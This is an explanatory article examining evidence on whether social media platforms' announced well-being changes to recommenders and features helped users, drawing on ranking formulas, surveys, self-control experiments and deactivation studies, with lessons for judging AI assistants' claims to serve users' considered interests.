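# Did Recommender Changes Announced as Well-Being Improvements Help Users? The Evidence, and Its Lessons for AI Assistants

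## What did platforms change for users' well-being, and what did they claim?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos that a system called a recommender selects and orders. Most recommenders rely heavily on predictions of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. By the end of 2017, former Facebook executives and investors were among those arguing that social media might be hurting its users, as Ortutay (2018) reported for the Associated Press in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*. Since then the large platforms have announced many well-being changes, which are changes to a feed or its features that the firm publicly justified by users' welfare.

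It is hard to tell from the announcements whether those changes helped users. A firm can mean well but barely change the feed, or it can change what people see, and even what they do, without making them better off. Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem when they say a product serves what its users would want on reflection, and platforms' longer record gives some idea of how to check such claims.

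### How a recommender ranks a feed

Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces the shift from these feeds to ones that also included posts reshared by friends, and then to feeds like TikTok's, which choose most posts by predicting what will interest the user.

*How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook, 2021) describes how the system ranks posts for an imaginary user called Juan. The system first gathers what Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared since his last login, plus some older posts that he missed or that his friends have since begun discussing. On average, there are more than 1,000 of these posts a day for each user. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. For each remaining post, neural networks trained on past behaviour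 estimate the probability that Juan will like, comment on or share it, using features such as the type of post and how often he interacts with its author. The system combines these estimates into one score and sorts the posts by it. Finally, it adjusts the mix, for instance to avoid showing several videos in a row.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls this formula a "value model" and finds such a sum at the core of most platform recommenders.

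Two invented posts show how much the ranking depends on the weights. Juan will probably like the first, a cousin's holiday photo, but probably won't comment on it. He is less likely to like the second, an argument about a local parking ban, but more likely to comment on it. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 4 |
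|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Parking quarrel | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The photo comes first with the lower comment weight, but the quarrel moves ahead of it once a comment weighs more than 2.5, as it does with the higher weight. Juan's tastes, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases.

Platforms kept the real weights in their ranking formulas secret for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes Twitter's 2023 release as the first time a major platform published its engagement formula. X still documents its score as a sum of weights times probabilities. It added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to a Russian trade report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). A blogger's walkthrough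 of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for reporting a post.

As the blogger points out, the weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not counts of what other people have done. Because people rarely copy links, copying a link can add less to the score than a like does, even though its weight is forty times larger. If the predicted chance is 0.001 for copying a link and 0.1 for a like, the link adds 0.02 to the score and the like adds 0.05.

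The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. Nobody has a good way to connect the placement of one post with a distant goal such as a contented user, whereas every post shown yields immediate feedback on whether the user engaged. Platforms partly fill this gap with surveys. Facebook said that it asks people whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers to decide how much each type of engagement counts. A platform can also predict how a user would answer the survey and add the prediction to a post's ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop of seven platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts. One reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual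 answers, where 1 is a perfect match, so the predictions are rough.

### How platforms measure a change

Before launching a new weight or feature, a platform usually runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the unchanged product. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of the change. Cunningham and colleagues say launch tests usually last one to two weeks. To measure longer-term effects, the firm can keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old version after launch. Teams typically compare results against holdouts over six to twelve months.

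Both methods can only compare what the firm records. Clicks and minutes are logged automatically, but someone has to ask users about mood or regret. The long-running experiments with chronological feeds that platforms described at the workshop also measured effects only on the people viewing the feeds, not on those who write the posts or on the viewers' friends. If a new ranking changes what people post once everyone has it, a test on a small share of viewers will miss that change.

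Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. Suppose users rate their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 on average, with an SD of 2. A change that raises the average to 7.2 has an effect of 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Small effects take many people to detect. With the standard targets of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a study needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and about 39,000 to detect one of 0.02 SD. A test of that second size is modest for Facebook but enormous for a university.

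### What the firms announced

Facebook gave the fullest argument for its change in advance. In December 2017, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, linked passive use, such as scrolling and reading, to feeling worse, and active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends, to feeling better (*Hard Questions*). The following month Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced a matching change to ranking in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, at the expense of posts from publishers and businesses. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing the product teams' goal from "relevant content" to "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

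In January 2019 YouTube said in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and less harmful misinformation, such as phony miracle cures. Human evaluators' judgements of videos help train the recommender. The affected videos stay on the site and can still appear in search results. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), TikTok said it already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator. It was also testing ways to interrupt runs of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, because a video that might be harmless alone could be harmful as part of a run.

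Several of the best-known well-being changes did not change the ranking formula. Instagram tested hiding the public count of likes for more than two years, mainly with young people in mind, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. Facebook, Instagram's owner, then let everyone choose whether to hide the counts (*Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook*, 2021). *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, by Instagram's head, Mosseri (2021), introduced a reminder that suggests a break after a stretch of scrolling. *New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023) described a daily limit for under-18s that stops the feed at 60 minutes until the teenager enters a passcode. Teenagers who turn off this default and then spend more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day get a prompt to set their own limit.

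Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta (formerly Facebook) announced in *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), combine the two approaches. They limit who can contact teenagers and what teenagers see, and under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of these limits. Meta extended the accounts to every country with Instagram by June 2025. That October, it tied their default content setting to PG-13, the American film rating that cautions parents of children under 13, according to Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents*.

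| Date | Change | The firm's own justification | Ranking or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Facebook favours posts likely to start conversations | Mosseri: "more opportunities to interact with the people they care about" | Ranking |
| January 2019 | YouTube recommends fewer "borderline" videos | YouTube: "a better experience for the YouTube community" | Ranking |
| 2019 to May 2021 | Instagram tests hidden like counts, then makes them optional | Facebook: to see if it might "depressurize people's experience" | Feature |
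| December 2021 | Instagram adds a break reminder | Mosseri: "that people feel good about the time they spend" | Feature |
| December 2021 | TikTok tests breaking up runs of similar videos | TikTok: "problematic if viewed in clusters" | Ranking |
| March 2023 | TikTok sets a 60-minute default limit for under-18s | Keenan: "requiring them to make an active decision" | Feature |
| September 2024 | Instagram moves teenagers into Teen Accounts | Meta: "help ensure their time is well spent" | Both |
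| October 2025 | Instagram adopts a PG-13 default for teenagers | Meta, of its teen tools in general: "safe, positive experiences" | Ranking, by narrowing what teenagers can see |

The last column matters for interpreting the evidence because a new ranking reaches everyone whose feed it orders, while an optional feature can directly affect only the people who turn it on. Some controls fall in between, because they change what the recommender shows but only for people who use them. Since November 2024 Instagram has been testing a button that resets a user's recommendations, and Meta's *User Control* lists a tool called "Your Algorithm", in which people name topics they want more or less of.

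### Four kinds of claim

The justifications in the table sound alike, and they commit the firms to quite different things.

Some claims state an intention, such as Zuckerberg's new goal for the product teams and TikTok's aim of a varied feed for each person. Checking an intention requires internal evidence, such as memos, the targets by which managers judged their teams, and decisions made when welfare and engagement conflicted. Even then, a company may turn out to have more than one goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the goals of the whole company, the results that a team must show against a holdout, the measures that decide a launch, and the terms in the ranking formula. For example, a company could include meaningful interactions in the formula and still decide its launches by the number of daily users.

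Exposure claims concern what the platform shows people, not how it affects them. Examples are YouTube's promise of fewer borderline recommendations and the PG-13 default. Testing such a claim requires counting what users actually saw, with and without the change, under a definition of the unwanted material fixed beforehand. Outsiders can do part of this by running test accounts and recording what appears. YouTube said that its change would apply to less than one percent of the content on the site, but the share of viewing affected could be quite different because views are very uneven. On a typical YouTube account, the top fifth of the videos draws 73% of the views, according to figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* later reported more than 30 separate changes aimed at borderline content, but the number of changes doesn't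 show how much exposure fell.

Claims about behaviour are the easiest for a firm to support because it already has the logs, but they can still mislead. Mosseri reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set break reminders keep them on, but if only 1% of teenagers set one, at most 1% would be getting reminders. Keenan wrote that a prompt had raised the use of TikTok's screen-time tools by 234%, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3.3%, or from 10% to 33%. Judging either figure requires the adoption rate, the share of eligible users who turn the feature on. Finding out whether the feature changed anything else, such as time spent, requires a randomised comparison of everyone offered it with people not offered it. Comparing those who chose a reminder with those who didn't would mix the effect of the reminder with the effect of whatever made them want one.

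A well-being claim is a claim that people's lives or experiences got better. Testing it requires the same kind of random comparison, but with an outcome such as mood, loneliness or people's own later judgement of their time, and the test has to run long enough for that outcome to change. The firms mostly hedged. Facebook wrote that hiding likes "might" relieve pressure, and YouTube wrote that it "believed" the experience would improve. Zuckerberg came closest to a plain statement, telling users that connecting with people they care about "can be good for our well-being", as Ortutay reported. Facebook also expected people to spend less time on the site, which at least suggests that it was willing to accept less use in exchange for the change.

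But the research behind that statement was about ways of using Facebook, and nobody had yet shown that a new ranking would lead people to use it in the beneficial ways. Ginsberg and Burke cited one experiment in which students assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students assigned to post or talk to friends. Their main evidence for the benefits of contact was a study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, in which people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression. The improvements were larger when the contact was with close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough. In another study they cited, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though a like is also a recorded interaction. For the 2018 change to deliver what Zuckerberg described, the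 new ranking had to bring up posts that people would discuss, the discussions had to resemble the exchanges between close friends in the Carnegie Mellon study, and those exchanges had to cause people to feel better. Predicting that someone will comment on a post doesn't establish whether the comment will be friendly or part of a quarrel.

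## What would show that a user is better off?

A well-being claim needs an outcome to measure, and the firms' announcements rarely named one. The obvious standard is a person's considered interests, meaning what they would endorse on informed reflection rather than what they click or ask for in the moment. This requires that they know roughly how the feed affects their time, mood and friendships, and what they would do without it, and that they aren't deciding while the next video is playing. Users judge for themselves what is good for them, so an evening of cooking videos meets the standard if the person thinks it over and decides it was a good evening.

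Nobody can observe considered interests directly, so firms and researchers rely on stand-ins.

| Measure | Example question or metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes per user per day | How long people stay |
| Return visits | Share of users who open the app on a given day | Whether people keep coming back |
| In-feed survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | An immediate verdict on one item |
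| Regret | Minutes that people later wish they had spent differently | A later verdict on a whole session |
| Bad-experience survey | Whether anyone bullied the user in the past week | Specific harms that logs can miss |
| Emotional-state scale | Agreement with "I was a happy person" | Mood and life satisfaction, whatever their cause |
| Price of quitting | Payment a user demands to deactivate for four weeks | The value of access while everyone else stays |

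### Why a longer session can be worth less

Platforms have the most data on time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can be misled by the seemingly reasonable assumption that people stay longer with things they like. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

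Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and who sees a feed one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side (a quality they call "moreishness"), and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until its interest runs out, and nothing from items after that. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Seeing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

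A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that, the reflective side wants to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't trigger the impulse. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

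Raising p lengthens the session and lowers its value. If the expected value falls below zero, the reflective side keeps the user off the platform.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so an item is worth a net 1 while interest lasts and −1 afterwards.

| Feed | p | q | Session length (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.900 | 11 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.50 | 0.923 | 14 | 12 |
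| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.900 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.900 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from 11 items to 14, but one is worth three units more to the user than the original and the other three units less. An A/B test that recorded only session length would score them equally. If the platform kept raising p, sessions would grow to about 20 items, at which point they would be worth nothing to the user, who would then abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of zero. If the more moreish items are also more enjoyable, however, engagement and value can rise together at first before diverging.

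Return visits are a better guide than minutes, because in the model the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. But they show only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The user in the example returns to the feed worth 1 as well as the one worth 12. The model also assumes people correctly predict what a visit will be like, but someone with a strong habit may return to a feed they would be better off without.

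Return visits are very important commercially, and Cunningham (2023) says in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because it makes people more likely to keep using the product. Participants at the workshop of seven platforms generally thought that other signals, especially scores for an item's quality, could raise retention further. In one Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the feed formula for a random group of users left out some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. This suggests that junk eventually drives some people away, but it doesn't show whether the people who stayed were better off.

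### What surveys add

Surveys ask people for their judgement instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences users stated in a survey with Twitter's engagement ranking. A survey of randomly chosen users also reaches people who never press a button, whereas a small minority of users does much of the clicking and reporting.

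Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants found that asking whether a post made the user angry often gave different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that most answers on five-point scales are a 4 or a 5. YouTube dealt with this by using a lopsided scale, from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

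A firm also chooses which question to use, and its reasons may have little to do with welfare. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how a team at Meta compared three questions about recommended videos in 18 countries. One asked whether the video was worth the user's time, and another how likely the user was to come back for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, the team's model correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answers about time left accuracy at 78%, while adding the answers about coming back raised it to 83%. The team then added predicted answers about coming back to the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

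Users probably did see fewer videos they disliked. But the team picked the question because it predicted return visits, so a good score on it is weak evidence of anything else. The "worth your time" question didn't predict return visits. It may be a poor question, or being worth someone's time may be different from bringing them back. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

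Some workshop participants said that a platform can also search for an innocuous survey question that happens to justify a controversial change. Cunningham and colleagues still think the most promising near-term way to improve ranking is to make wider use of surveys about individual items, along with better measures of quality. They know of no clear public evidence that such surveys raise retention, although several platforms reported privately that at least one of their surveys correlated with it. Most platforms at the workshop already used these surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use across the industry as "far from pervasive".

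Asking users whether they regret their time on a platform lets them judge it later, and perhaps more calmly. In the best-known version, Elon Musk promised after buying Twitter to optimise "unregretted user-minutes", sometimes given as user-seconds. *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter* (Gogarty and Seavey, 2023), written for the watchdog Media Matters, reported that Musk called this "the metric that matters most". But it was unclear what the metric was or how the company measured it. Some months later Musk posted a figure for total user-seconds, which measures only time spent. Fortune (2024) found even that figure vague and hard to compare with anything at Instagram or TikTok.

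X doesn't appear to have published a question about regret, a method for converting the answers into seconds, or any results. It released the code for its new recommender in January 2026, PPC Land reported, and Social Media Today read the release as a guide to how X tries to maximise engagement. The public weights for likes, replies and reports don't measure regret, because someone can regret an hour of scrolling without wanting to report any of the posts.

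The metric would be flawed even if X measured it perfectly, because it counts regretted minutes as zero and not as a loss. Suppose a user spends 45 minutes on one feed and regrets a tenth of them, but spends 100 minutes on another and regrets half. The first feed yields 40.5 unregretted minutes and the second yields 50, so a platform that maximised the total would choose the second.

Surveys of recent bad experiences are narrower. Meta's TRIPS survey tracked the share of Facebook and Instagram users who reported encountering bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the past seven days. Meta also asked Instagram users about such encounters in another internal survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The University of Southern California's Neely Center surveys people about their experiences on different platforms for its own index. These surveys can pick up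 harm that automated systems miss, because whether a message amounts to harassment can depend on who sent it and what happened before.

Bad experiences are also easier to change than general well-being. One workshop participant's platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that making people happier overall was quite difficult. But counting bad experiences can mislead. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, an improvement that a yes-or-no question would miss. Well-being also doesn't necessarily change when the number of bad experiences does. When Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's feeds for six months in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, reports of negative experiences rose but measured well-being didn't change.

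Emotional-state scales come closest to what most people mean by being better off. Respondents report their happiness, anxiety or depression over a period such as three weeks, and researchers often combine the answers into an index, as in a 2020 experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram. But work, health and family affect the answers far more than a feed does. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, so a smaller study that finds no effect may have missed one. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as users with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

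### Do people want to use social media less?

Another way to find out what people want on reflection is to let them restrict their own future behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did this with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts in spring 2020. According to a tracking app, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

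The experiment had two treatments, which the researchers assigned independently. One paid people about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

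The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually could not override immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who wanted every minute they spent on these apps would have no reason to pay for a tool that reduces that time.

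Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more now than one would have chosen in advance. They fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that such problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits cut use by only 22 minutes a day. The estimate is higher because, in the model, giving in today strengthens the habit and so raises use tomorrow. Unlike the 22 minutes, the 31% depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. Estimates for individuals range from under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

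The payments and the time limits both reduced signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. The payments also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, but the limits' effect on the index was too small to distinguish from zero. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change detectably. A firm that tested time limits only with a mood scale could therefore have concluded that they did nothing, although people were willing to pay for them.

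The participants were volunteers at the start of a pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their own ideal use. An option that users had to find in a settings menu would probably have less effect. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) also warn that overuse does not prove that social media harms people overall. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than most users would want to be paid to give up a platform entirely.

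### What does the price of quitting measure?

The payment people demand to quit a platform can be misleading evidence that it benefits them, even though naming a price makes them weigh everything they get from it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show why in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. The students valued three situations.

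| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student quits | Demand $55 | Demand $47 |
| The student quits while others are also being paid to quit | Demand $39 | Demand $37 |
| All participating students on campus quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on their campus, although about 90% put a positive value on their own access. Users who wished the platform did not exist most often cited fear of missing out as their reason for staying. Respondents did not feel this way about all phone apps. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

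The result is less firm for TikTok than the dollar figures suggest, because only 33% of TikTok's own users said they would prefer a world without it. The students were also valuing a joint deactivation that had not happened. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023, working paper) explains that the deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's presence even more negatively. Other age groups may feel differently.

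Still, because such a trap is possible, the price a user would demand to quit a product doesn't prove that the product makes them better off. A hypothetical student might value life at 0 on a campus without the platform, −10 when everyone including the student uses it, and −60 when the student alone is left out. The student would demand 50 to quit alone but would pay 10 for everyone to quit. An economist who saw only the first number would record a benefit of 50 from a product that makes the student worse off. The price includes the harm of being left out, which exists only because everyone else is on the platform.

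User-by-user experiments have the same problem. If researchers take this one student off the platform and compare them with classmates who stay, the student ends up 50 worse off, and the platform looks beneficial. That is an accurate measure of what happens when one person leaves, but it misses the harm the platform does to everyone on campus, because the student and the classmates all still live among people who use it. An A/B test of a feed change can fail in a similar way. A ranking that relieved the pressure to keep up with friends might do little for one user whose friends still had the old feed, but help a great deal once they all had the new one. To detect that, researchers would need to give the change to whole friendship groups, schools or regions and compare them with others that didn't get it.

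### Are considered interests stable enough to use?

One objection to this standard is that people have no settled view to discover. Their answers change with the wording of a question, and they may not approve in the morning of what they wanted at eleven the night before. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences are their "actual" ones. But a tired nurse who watches silly videos after a shift may understand their need for rest better then than they do the next day, when they feel they should have read a novel. A second objection is that the standard is paternalistic, because a firm that may say clicks don't reflect what users really want can replace users' preferences with its own idea of a good life.

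Ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, since it always favors what users want in the moment. A platform can let users choose in advance, tell them what is known about the effects, and let them change their minds, without deciding which of their preferences are the real ones. In *Digital Addiction*, nobody told participants how much phone use was too much. Before the treatments began, 42% said that they used their phones the right amount, and anyone in the limit group was free to set no limit. Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for individual features. Under this test, a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time later.

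This answers most of the charge of paternalism, because the user makes the judgement, but only part of the charge of instability. If someone's informed choices keep reversing between evening and morning, they have no considered interest on that point, and a firm shouldn't claim to be serving one. Choosing in advance also can't free users from a collective trap, because their own settings don't change whether their classmates use Instagram. The reply is weakest for teenagers, the intended users of many of the changes that Instagram and TikTok announced. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may still lack a settled view of how much use would serve them in the long run, so parents, firms or legislators make part of the judgement for them.

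## What happens to people who leave a platform, and what does that say about changing it?

The most direct way to find out what a platform does to its users is a deactivation study, in which researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using the platform for a set time, then compare them with users who carried on. Comparing heavy users with light users is cheaper, but unhappy people may use social media more, or less, for reasons unrelated to its effects.

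In the weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, economists led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow ran an early study of what happens when people deactivate Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users and tested the effect of four weeks away, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026). Those who left reported greater life satisfaction and more time with their families, yet most went back when the experiment ended. Going back doesn't prove that Facebook was good for them, and the same is true of return visits in general.

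### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Two years later, some of the same economists ran a much larger version of the experiment, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). It was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 presidential election. Other experiments in the project changed the feed itself. Eight of the paper's 27 authors worked at Meta. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text.

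Meta recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, until the day after the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were asked to leave for at least a week, the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp.

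After the election, a survey asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index on which higher scores mean a better emotional state.

Some people in the six-week group went back early. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this by scaling up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on someone who stayed away. For Facebook, this raises the difference from about 0.052 standard deviations to 0.060.

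| Improvement (standard deviations) | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be luck. If leaving made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in fewer than one experiment in a thousand (a p-value below 0.001). Instagram's p-value is 0.016, which would normally pass the 0.05 threshold. But the team tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests about three would pass by chance alone. Adjusting for this raises Instagram's p-value to 0.14, which misses the threshold the team set in advance, and Facebook's to 0.002. Someone interested only in mood might reasonably prefer the unadjusted figures, but the evidence for Instagram is weaker either way.

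People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among the participants who let the researchers track their apps, about a quarter of the total, leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. Roughly three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including 4 minutes a day to Instagram. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. Allcott and Gentzkow's 2018 study had found a bigger shift to offline activities, but it relied on self-reported time use.

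The experiment compared Facebook or Instagram with whatever people opened instead, such as TikTok, YouTube or a web browser. People who left Instagram didn't spend more time offline, so that can't easily explain their gain. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effects mostly reflect how the experience of using these two platforms differs from that of using other apps.

The effects also varied between groups. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half that in every other group of users. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than it helped younger adults. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four groups of Instagram users narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, so the result for young women needs to be replicated. The experiment included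 no one under 18, although many of the changes platforms have announced were for teenagers.

### How large is the effect?

A gain of 0.060 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average change across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues also give several benchmarks.

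| Comparison | Size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 |
| Worsening of the control groups' mood around the election | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| College graduates compared with other people | 0.09 |
| Average of seven earlier trials of giving up social media | 0.11 |
| People earning $50,000 to $100,000 compared with people earning less | 0.16 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness training | 0.27 |
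| Rise in distress among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | 0.48 |

Leaving Facebook improved people's mood about 22% as much as the average psychological intervention does, and leaving Instagram about 15% as much. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as the rise in young people's distress. This doesn't mean that Instagram caused 17% of that rise, because one person leaving for a few weeks is very different from a whole generation growing up with the platform.

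Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, considers effects of this size meaningless. Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, quotes him as setting the threshold for telling real psychological effects from noise at 0.21 standard deviations, and for effects people would notice at 0.41. The average psychological intervention also falls short of the second threshold. A fixed threshold for noise makes little sense, because the amount of noise depends on how many people take part. Ferguson is more convincing when he warns that very large samples make trivial relationships statistically significant. They can also make the bias from a small flaw in a study statistically significant, and a small flaw could be enough to produce an effect of 0.06.

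### Could the way the study was run explain the result?

The people who took part may not be typical Facebook users. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the study. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble regular users in education, race, party and platform use, but they acknowledge that volunteers may differ in ways they couldn't measure. This could bias the results in either direction. People willing to leave for $25 a week may already suspect that the platform is bad for them, while the heaviest compulsive users may have refused.

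Dropouts are another concern, because people in the six-week group were about two percentage points more likely to finish the final survey. The Facebook effect on the index was still above zero under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. The Facebook users who left happened to start in a slightly worse mood, which the analysis took into account.

The outcomes are all self-reported, and Ferguson objects that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. The researchers took the questions from the well-being section of the European Social Survey and found that the answers were consistent with each other and with other measures of emotional state. That is good enough for measuring ordinary mood, but it wouldn't support a claim about clinical depression.

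Ferguson also doubts that we can learn much about ordinary days from an experiment run at the height of a presidential campaign. The researchers reply that only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, and that they found no significant difference in benefit between politically active users and others. The second reply is weak because a comparison between two halves of a sample has about twice the margin of error of the overall estimate, so it could easily miss a real difference. The estimates were also somewhat larger for the politically active. Leaving a platform might therefore help people less in a politically quieter year.

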